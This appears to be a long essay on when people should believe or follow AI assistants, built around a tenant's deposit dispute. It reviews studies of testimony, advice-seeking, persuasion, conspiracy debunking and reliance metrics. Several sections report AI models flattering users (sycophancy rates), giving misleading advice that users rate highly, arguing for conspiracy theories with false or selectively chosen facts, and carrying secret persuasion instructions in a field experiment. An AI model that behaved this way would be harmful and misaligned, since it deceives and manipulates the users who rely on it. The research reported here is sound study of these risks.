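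People on the forum LessWrong have argued over a practical version of this question. In the post *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT argues that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words. According to the post, text from language models had no such thinking behind it as of 2025, so people shouldn't share it as if someone had written it. One commenter replied that much writing is about the world, and that what matters is whether it is accurate. If a future model proved a theorem in a form a computer could check and then explained the proof in English, readers could use the explanation without caring about the model's state of mind. Another commenter objected that if we shouldn't quote a source we can't question, we shouldn't quote books or the dead either, and that a model is easier to question than they are.

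These replies work for text that readers can check or question, but much of what people tell each other isn't like that. A comment on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that even if language models have minds, the text they produce is not the testimony of the person who posts it. Neither reply answers this point. Suppose the assistant drafts a letter for the tenant that includes the sentence "I cleaned the carpet every month." The landlord will take this as the tenant's word, but no fact about the model can make it so. The tenant can adopt the sentence by checking that it is true and signing the letter, but a tenant who signs without reading has given their word for something they may not believe.

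### Judging a source that only resembles a speaker

Freiman (2024), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks that beliefs people get from assistants need their own category. People who read an instrument interpret a sign, such as the height of a column of mercury, but an assistant's user takes in a statement in ordinary language. Testimony also consists of statements, but philosophers usually assume that a human makes them. Freiman therefore proposes "technology-based beliefs", which people form from the content of a statement that has no human speaker. The category describes the tenant's situation well, but it doesn't help the tenant decide whether to believe the "no", because a technology-based belief can come from a good system or a bad one. Iizuka's classification is more useful for that decision because it focuses on what the user does with the answer, specifically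 whether they take it at face value.

The resemblance to a speaker can mislead people. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, explain this using two senses of "transparent". A system is transparent in the first sense if people can see how it works and what data it learned from, and in the second if they stop noticing it, as an experienced carpenter stops noticing a hammer. Chatbots are transparent only in the second sense. They are easy to use, write clearly, say "I" and respond to objections, so users can experience them as what the philosopher Don Ihde called a "quasi-other", something more than an object but less than an animal or a person.

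Heersmink and colleagues argue that people trust chatbots too readily, whichever theory of testimony is right. Some philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, think we are entitled to believe an intelligible statement unless we have a reason to doubt it, because intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source. Others think we need positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. A chatbot's answers are intelligible, and users can mistake their fluency and confidence for evidence of reliability. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo had painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, almost 300 years after his death, though by July it gave the date as 1502.

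That correction made ChatGPT more accurate, but Heersmink and colleagues think trustworthiness takes more than accuracy. They adopt Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy party also signals what others can and can't count on it for. An assistant that is right about tenancy law 90% of the time, and just as fluent when it is wrong, would be fairly competent but wouldn't adequately signal when users can't count on it.

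Magnus examines five methods people use to judge unfamiliar sources and finds problems with all of them when the source is a chatbot. The last column of the table adds what the tenant could still do.

| Method | Problem with chatbots | What the tenant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: is this an established source? | A chatbot has a model of how people write but not of the world, so it can't be an authority | Judge the authority of the sources it cites |
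| Style: does it sound like an expert? | It writes like an expert whether or not it is right | Very little |
| Content: is the claim plausible? | This can only rule out absurd answers, because a chatbot doesn't separate guesses from claims | Reject an answer that misdescribes the lease |
| Calibration: is it right about things I already know? | Success on one topic says little about the next, and earlier messages can affect later answers | Test it on closely related questions in new conversations |
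| Sampling: do several sources agree? | Asking several chatbots adds little, and anyone who consults other sources may not need the chatbot | Compare the answer with a source written by people |

The objection about authority has weakened the most over time. Magnus recalls two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told one of them that the cases were in legal databases, which it could not search. Assistants can now search, and the tenant can open the page they cite. Magnus also grants that a small model trained only on records of the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, but he replies that a chatbot's representation of a game would be only a small part of its model of everything people write. If that representation gives the right answer often enough, though, it is hard to see why its origin in text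 should disqualify it.

The objection about style is the strongest, and it still applies to better models. A sign of expertise helps only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. If an assistant writes equally well in both cases, its style doesn't help the tenant tell which answers are right, even when most of them are. In discussing sampling, Magnus overlooks a good reason to consult a chatbot first. A tenant might spend all evening finding the right section of a statute, but only five minutes checking a section that the assistant has named.

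Magnus ends with a rule adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that people shouldn't trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. In practice he doesn't hold all machines to this standard, and he believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. Most people could give a simple reason for believing it, such as that the shop wants to sell its stock and tracks it. The tenant could give a comparable reason for believing the assistant if it had a good record on leases, or if it quoted the statute and the tenant had read the passage.

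### Advice depends on the person

A tenant who knows that the landlord can't charge still has to decide what to do. Testimony is about how things are, while advice is about what a particular person should do, so good advice depends on that person's aims and circumstances. The claim that landlords may not charge for ordinary wear can be true for every tenant in a country, but the advice to refuse to pay the $850 may be right for only some of them.

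In the earlier example, refusing the landlord's offer was worth $900 on average to a tenant who was 90% confident of getting the full $1,000, only $50 more than the offer. If the dispute would cost the tenant a day's wages, refusing is probably a mistake. It is a much worse mistake if the tenant needs the money by Friday for the deposit on the next flat, or needs a reference from this landlord. In all these cases the assistant's claim about the law would be true, but its advice to refuse would still be bad. A tenant with savings who hates giving in to landlords might be right to refuse. Advice can also be good when the assistant has the law wrong, as with "Photograph the carpet before you return the keys."

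Reading the statute doesn't tell the tenant whether the advice is good. An assistant can be an authority on tenancy law without being one on this tenant's life. Even someone who thinks an authority's verdict should replace the tenant's own reasons about the law could still let the tenant rely on their own reasons about money and risk.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished command, which rests on the speaker's will, from counsel, which gives reasons based on the good of the person who receives it. He thought that nobody could claim a right to be another person's counsellor, and that a good counsellor's interests must not conflict with those of the person they advise. Hinchman sees telling as an invitation to trust, and advising as an invitation to trust the adviser's judgement about what the other person should do.

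An assistant's advice is usually invited, because the user has asked for it. But the tenant who asks about the carpet hasn't asked whether to keep living with the flatmate who spilled wine on it, and an assistant that volunteered an opinion on that would be overstepping. Hobbes's condition about interests is harder to meet. The assistant may have no interests of its own, but the company that provides it benefits when users like the advice and come back. Competence matters too, and it can vary within a single conversation. An assistant may be able to explain the law on deposits well but be in a poor position to judge whether the landlord is a bully, because it has heard only the tenant's side.

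### What people ask for

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) separates advice from information in much the same way. Anthropic counted a conversation as guidance if the user asked what they should do in their own life, and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. "May the landlord keep my deposit?" would probably not count, but "should I take the $850?" would. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept roughly 639,000 from different users, of which 37,657 (about 6%) sought guidance. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

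An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Users pushed back most in conversations about relationships, a subject on which an assistant is poorly placed to give a verdict.

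In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people phrase personal questions to language models. They say a user treats a model as an oracle when the user asks it for a judgement or decision on a subjective personal matter, rather than for help in reaching one. They applied this distinction to 60,376 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 8,526 from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. About 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts were personal questions of the relevant kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

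| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help | Share asking for a verdict (WildChat, ThoughtTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | "Is my landlord trying to cheat me?" | "What might explain this letter?" | Over 90% in both |
| Judging right and wrong | "Was I rude to him?" | "How might he have taken it?" | Over 90% in both |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I take the $850?" | "What are my options?" | 44%, 45% |
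| Writing to someone | "Write him a reply" | "Make my draft more polite" | 56%, 52% |

The figures above 90% may reflect how people ordinarily phrase questions in English more than they reflect deference. People often ask their friends "Was I rude?" and then argue with the answer. Few would ask a friend or a machine "What factors might shape whether I was rude?" The shares for choosing what to do are more informative, because "What are my options?" is a natural question.

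Measuring changes over time avoids some of this problem. Cheng and colleagues had 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude run their chat histories, 140,834 messages in all, through an automated classifier. The odds that a given user's personal question asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. However, requests for verdicts did not rise significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the models to write personal messages for them less often. WildChat showed no significant overall trend either. Only 12 of the 52 users correctly identified their own most common type of request, and 23 said they used AI more than they would like.

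In an experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision in a chat with a language model. They told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. People asked for a verdict in 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. This suggests that people give machines an authority they don't give each other. But the researchers had also instructed the model to behave like a human participant in the second condition, so its replies differed as well as its label. The difference was already present in people's second messages, after only one reply, which makes the label a more likely explanation but doesn't rule out an effect of the replies.

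Participants who described AI in warmer terms beforehand were also more likely to ask for a verdict. This makes some sense on Baier's account, because people who see warmth in an assistant may expect good will from it. Alternatively, people who like getting advice from AI may describe it warmly.

### What people do with the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed its advice.

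In the control group, 59.5% said the same, so the difference of 16 percentage points is more informative. People may tend to say they followed advice when a researcher asks, and hobby suggestions are easy to follow. Still, 62% of participants with the most severe problems reported following the advice, and the researchers found no clear sign that people were more cautious when more was at stake. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the reported rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. This could mean that the advice fitted people's circumstances better, or only that it felt more personal. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting benefit to well-being compared with the conversations about hobbies.

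People who follow advice often don't follow it blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were much less willing to adopt an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. At least some users therefore respond to the reasons and not only to the source.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for cases where users had deferred too much to the assistant. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. In their terms, an exchange disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. Because a conversation rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured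 the potential for disempowerment. They rated that potential as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions in many areas of life.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for false beliefs. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, replied "perfect" and came back for the next message. Others asked whether they were in the wrong and accepted the assistant's description of someone as "toxic" or "narcissistic".

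Users often liked these exchanges. In a separate set of rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading users who never found out, and Baier's test condemns trust that depends on that kind of ignorance.

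People's preferences also depend on the question they are asked. When Cheng and colleagues asked raters which of two replies they preferred, raters chose the one that left the judgement to the user 46% of the time. When asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, raters chose it 53% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance.

### What transcripts can show about belief

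Transcripts are good evidence of what users request, and they can also reveal users' attitudes. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users who regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted complained, for example, that "you made me do stupid things". People don't normally talk to a faulty thermometer like that. These users sound let down, so some users apparently trust assistants in Baier's sense, whether or not an assistant can deserve that trust.

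Transcripts are much weaker evidence of belief. If the tenant writes "thanks, that's clear", they may have accepted the "no" or just be ending the conversation. Even "you're right" doesn't show that the assistant changed the tenant's mind, because the tenant may already have thought so. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from its data whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom users would otherwise have asked. Users mentioned seeking other support in 22% of guidance conversations, but the rest may have sought it without saying so.

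Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had been harmed, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and regretted an action in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but they could have detected one only if the user recognised it in the same conversation. They think their figures are probably a lower bound, partly because people who regret following advice may not go back to tell the assistant.

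The figures could also be too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.01%, more than half of the 0.018%. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level on a four-level scale, but that is a lenient test for such rare events. Some users may also have held their false beliefs before the conversation began.

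To measure how an assistant affects people's beliefs, researchers would have to ask people what they think before and after its answer, and compare them with people who got a different answer or none. Luettgau and colleagues had a comparison group and a follow-up, but they asked about actions, which don't always reflect beliefs. For example, a tenant who is convinced that the landlord can't charge may still take the $850 because the rent is due.

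## Learning from an argument without trusting its source

A tenant who follows the assistant's argument and finds it good can conclude, without trusting the assistant, that the landlord isn't allowed to charge for the carpet. The assistant then doesn't have to be an authority on housing law or a speaker who takes responsibility for the claim.

### Arguments and testimony

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square and asks an enslaved boy how to make one with twice the area. The boy gets it wrong twice before Socrates's questions lead him to see that the square built on the diagonal is the right size. He believes this because of what he can see in the drawing, so his reason would be just as good if the questions had come from Brandom's parrot, which doesn't understand what it says. Someone who believes a claim only on testimony, by contrast, has no reason to believe it without the speaker's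 word.

Suppose the assistant adds that even if the tenant had ruined the carpet, the landlord couldn't charge the full $600 for a new one. A carpet like this lasts ten years, this one was eight years old, and a landlord may recover only the value that was lost, so the charge can't exceed $120. The tenant then learns that the assistant often invents legal details. If they had simply believed the figure, they would now have no reason to believe it. If they had followed the argument, they would still know that $120 is two tenths of $600, and they could look up the carpet's age in the inventory. But they would need another source for the ten-year lifespan and the rule about lost value, because they had accepted both on the assistant's word.

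Users also have to trust an assistant not to leave out evidence. In a deductive argument the premises guarantee the conclusion, so a missing fact matters only if it shows that a premise is false. Most everyday arguments don't offer that guarantee. Suppose an assistant finds 20 tribunal decisions, 17 in favour of landlords and three in favour of tenants, and cites only those three to a tenant. The tenant could confirm that all three are real and relevant and still be misled, because the assistant left out the other 17.

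Some arguments are too hard for the user to judge. Seeming convincing, like sounding expert, is then evidence for a conclusion only if it is more common when the conclusion is true. If the tenant finds 80% of the assistant's arguments for true conclusions convincing and 40% of those for false ones, being convinced doubles the odds that the conclusion is true. If the assistant argues so well that both figures are 80%, being convinced leaves the odds unchanged. An assistant's arguments can therefore become less informative to someone who can't check them as the assistant gets better at arguing.

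### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, places all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function on a single line, which gives the best possible control over how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Alpöge published the proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean, with a four-page note that doesn't contain it. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Reading the proof at one line a second would take about 200 days without a break. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding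 the argument.

Nobody had to trust Claude, or Alpöge, to accept the proof. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed what people should ask about a Lean proof written by AI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), describes his four questions:

1. Does the formal statement say what it should?
2. Does all of the code compile?
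3. Has anyone quietly changed a definition or added an axiom, so that a false proof would pass?
4. Could the kernel itself have a fault?

Dozens of people compiled the archive, which took about 100 gigabytes of memory, and the proof files they exported were identical. To rule out a hidden change, members of the Lean community rewrote the hypothesis in a separate file using only Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the same statement. The fourth question was fair, because Lean's official kernel had once contained a fault that could have let a false proof through. Several independently written kernels checked the exported proof, one in 27 minutes. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof on 21 November.

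The computer can't check whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People wrote that statement before the proof existed, as part of the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts had examined it since. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the archive, concerns J. L. Nielsen's argument that the proof was invalid because some conditions defined along the way were vacuously true, meaning that they hold for anything they are applied to. Such a condition can make an intermediate result weaker than its name suggests, but it can't weaken the final theorem, whose statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. The statement matters so much because a vacuous condition there would be a serious fault.

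### Whether the proof gives anyone a reason

Philosophers and mathematicians have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. Fukui recounts Thomas Tymoczko's objection that accepting this proof brought an empirical element into mathematics. On this view, people who accept the Riemann proof have very good evidence that a proof exists, like the evidence a reliable instrument might give, but they haven't grasped the proof. William Thurston argued in the 1990s that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. By that standard the archive had delivered little by late November, though people had begun to work on it. A rewrite of 25 November cut the proof to about 76,000 lines of code, and a 265-page guide for human readers explained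 much of it but left 13 hypotheses unproved.

But mathematicians already accept theorems whose proofs they haven't followed. The original proof classifying the finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. The Lean proof also differs from an oracle's answer, because anyone who doubts a line can look up what it follows from, and each step is small enough to check. In Brandom's terms, someone who asserts the hypothesis can meet a challenge by showing the doubter where to run the check, without vouching for anyone. So the archive contains reasons in the logical sense, and it justifies the claim. But nobody could yet use it to explain why the hypothesis is true, and most people who believe the result rely on the testimony of those who ran the check.

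Formalising an argument in Lean can also serve the same purpose as being asked for reasons. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist with no mathematical training, thought they had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee declined to search the long manuscript for an error and suggested formalising it in Lean. To do this, Fukui had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and it became obvious that the manuscript didn't prove it.

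The tenant can't get this kind of help with the carpet, because Lean could confirm that $120 follows from the premises but not that carpets last ten years.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Ordinary users get arguments full of premises like that one, and experiments can test whether the arguments persuade them or they just defer to the machine. The best-known experiments concern belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence against it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand report that belief in the theory fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted at least two months, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

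A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 participants. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, when the AI kept its replies short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence. If people had been deferring to the AI, its opinion alone should have changed their minds at least a little.

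In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) kept the evidence the same but changed its apparent source. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 21% suspected an AI, but excluding them didn't change the result.

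In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when people thought they were arguing with an AI and by nearly twice as much when they thought they were arguing with a human. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more when the subject is personal, and that people have become warier of AI. But they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people may have been more sceptical in general and harder to persuade, and removing them from only one group could have exaggerated the difference. The excluded participants resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

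Neither experiment suggests that people changed their minds because the speaker was a machine, but that doesn't mean they relied on the argument alone. Someone who hears that a photograph was taken in 1969, or that steel weakens well below its melting point, usually can't check this during the conversation. They judge how the fact bears on the theory but accept the fact itself on the chatbot's word, as the tenant did with the lifespan of carpets.

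### What a label changes

Other experiments have separated the quality of an argument from the label on it. Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, showed office workers emails in which one employee advised another, and asked how likely the recipient was to follow the advice. The change in this estimate was about 7 points lower, out of 100, when the emails were marked "Edited by ChatGPT". It was 19 points higher for a strong argument than for a weak one, and 21 points higher for a reliable sender than for an unreliable one. Both of these effects were about the same with and without the label, so readers discounted the labelled emails but still considered what was in them. However, the participants were predicting someone else's reaction, which may differ from their own.

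Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that labelling a comment as written by a human or an AI can affect how people judge its logic. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Everyone saw the same comments, but the labels differed. On a five-point scale, fallacious comments scored 3.35 when labelled as human and 2.53 when labelled as AI, while sound comments got similar scores under every label. Fallacious comments with no label scored 2.40, which suggests that the human label made people more lenient, not that the AI label made them harsher. People who saw the human label also spent less time on the task, and they were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones than people who saw the AI label.

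Distrust of a source can also be reasonable. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of them first read a warning that the model was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the change in beliefs by 28%, and the people who read it wrote more and argued more. Someone who has heard that a source is biased has reason to suspect that it is leaving out evidence, so it makes sense to discount its argument somewhat even if each fact it offers is true. The experiment didn't try to establish how biased the model was, so we can't tell whether 28% was too much or too little.

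### Persuasive facts that may be false

If people respond to evidence but can't check it, false evidence should persuade them too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were more persuasive than models told to use stories or appeal to moral values. They moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

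The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The models seem to have made more errors because they made so many claims, and the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. A Llama model told to make up information became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This is only partly reassuring for the tenant, because the false claims apparently didn't make the models less persuasive either.

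Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Share of false claims when arguing for it |
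|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. People also rated the arguments from the version without safeguards as stronger when it was promoting a theory. GPT-5.2 was an exception among the newer models because it usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions. Belief fell by 14 points even when it was told to promote the theory.

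Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting theories by about two-thirds, and in some conversations it argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. But participants' belief still rose by 4.6 points on average. Costello and colleagues think the model did this by selecting suggestive facts and omitting their context. Checking individual claims would not have protected these participants, just as checking the three tribunal decisions would not protect the tenant.

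### Out-arguing the experts

Language models can now produce such arguments better than skilled people can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with several groups of human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 also asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by 21.

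The models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much they can write. They replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took a minute and a half and averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few conditions, the gap between these figures is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that people gave extra weight to accurate claims.

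There are several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add some support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last would be a mistake in itself. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

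In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### When nobody asked for the argument

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. The researchers built the assistant, and 3,160 Americans used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, it had secret instructions to argue against some participants' views of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

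The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these would have been shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The smaller effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It was smaller partly because 40% of the people in the secret campaign never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their opinions would have moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately and such effects fade.

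The result is also some evidence that people don't simply absorb the opinions of a familiar assistant. Participants had come to trust the assistant slightly more over the first month, so if they did, its asides should have had more influence. But a passing remark is a weaker test than a direct answer, because these users had asked about something else, whereas the tenant asked about the deposit and wants to know what the assistant thinks.

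### Being persuaded and reasoning well

A large change of opinion doesn't show that someone has reasoned well. We could test this better by adapting the measure used earlier for assistants, which compares how often they revise after good and bad objections. For people, we would subtract the change in belief after misleading arguments from the change after accurate ones. With standard GPT-4o, Costello and colleagues' figures give 12.9 − 11.9, or 1 point, which is not reliably different from zero. When the model had to be accurate, the difference was about 6 points. It grew because the model had less misleading material to offer and sometimes refused to argue for the theory at all, not because the participants had become better judges.

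This doesn't show that the participants reasoned badly either. They started out unsure about the theory, then heard a dozen or so specific claims that would have supported it if true. A juror who believes a skilfully forged letter may be reasoning well from bad evidence. People can guard against false premises only by checking them or by knowing how reliable their source is. If they can't check the premises, they again need grounds for trusting the source.

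Some results do favour the truth. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting a theory moved only 7% that far. Debunking also made many more people willing to post against the theory, but promoting a theory did much less to make people willing to post in its favour, even when it had changed their beliefs just as much. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry that sharing something false will hurt their reputation. Brandom would expect this difference, since someone who posts a claim may have to defend it.

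After the misleading conversations in their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had deceived them, and had it rebut its own false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. Participants may have found the accurate evidence more convincing once they had heard both sides. But they had also just learned that their source was unreliable, and everyone heard the rebuttal last, so some may have followed the latest argument.

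## How presentation changes what users accept

People who can't check an assistant's premises have to judge its answer by what they see on the screen. The assistant could have given the tenant its "no" with three links, with a "high confidence" label, or as "I'm not sure, but I don't think so." The verdict is the same in each version, but people may accept some versions more often than others.

### Measuring reliance

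Overreliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its answer when it is right. Both can be expressed as rates:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers given

underreliance = right answers rejected / right answers given

In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its developer then adds an explanation to every answer.

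| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Overreliance | 75% | 90% |

Users now accept 97 answers instead of 91, but they have not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 20 points to about 9. This overstates the change, because users already accepted nearly all the right answers. Psychologists often use a measure that allows for this:

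*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted),

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0.97 without explanations and 0.96 with them, so users' discrimination has hardly changed. If these are yes-or-no questions, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Users then get 81 questions right in both cases (76 + 5 and 79 + 2). The developer could still truthfully announce that underreliance had fallen by three-quarters.

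Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, distinguish two faults in how people use advice. People can rely on it too much or too little overall, or they can fail to tell when it is better than their own judgement. Counting how often people agree with an assistant measures neither fault well, because they may already have had the same answer in mind. Bo and colleagues therefore had participants answer each question before and after reading the advice, and examined what participants did when the advice contradicted their first answer.

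### Expressed confidence and doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. Participants chose between using the model's answer and looking up the answer themselves, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of such experiments (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026).

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
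|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, though the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is unlikely to be. Nearly all the least trusted phrases also contained "maybe", so we can't tell how much of the effect came from "not sure".

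Phrases like these help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the assistant expresses more doubt about answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it expresses doubt at random, users will reject right and wrong answers alike, unless the doubt prompts them to check.

In a September 2023 experiment, 404 Americans answered yes-or-no medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. When its answers were all confident, people agreed with 80.9% of them. When some began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", agreement fell to 74.8%, and the share of people's final answers that were correct rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. The improvement came on questions the search engine had got wrong, although its expressions of doubt matched its errors poorly. Checking may explain these results. People reported doing their own web search for 34% of the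 doubtful answers and 23% of the confident ones. Those who had no AI, most of whom searched the web, got 74.2% correct, about the same as the best AI group.

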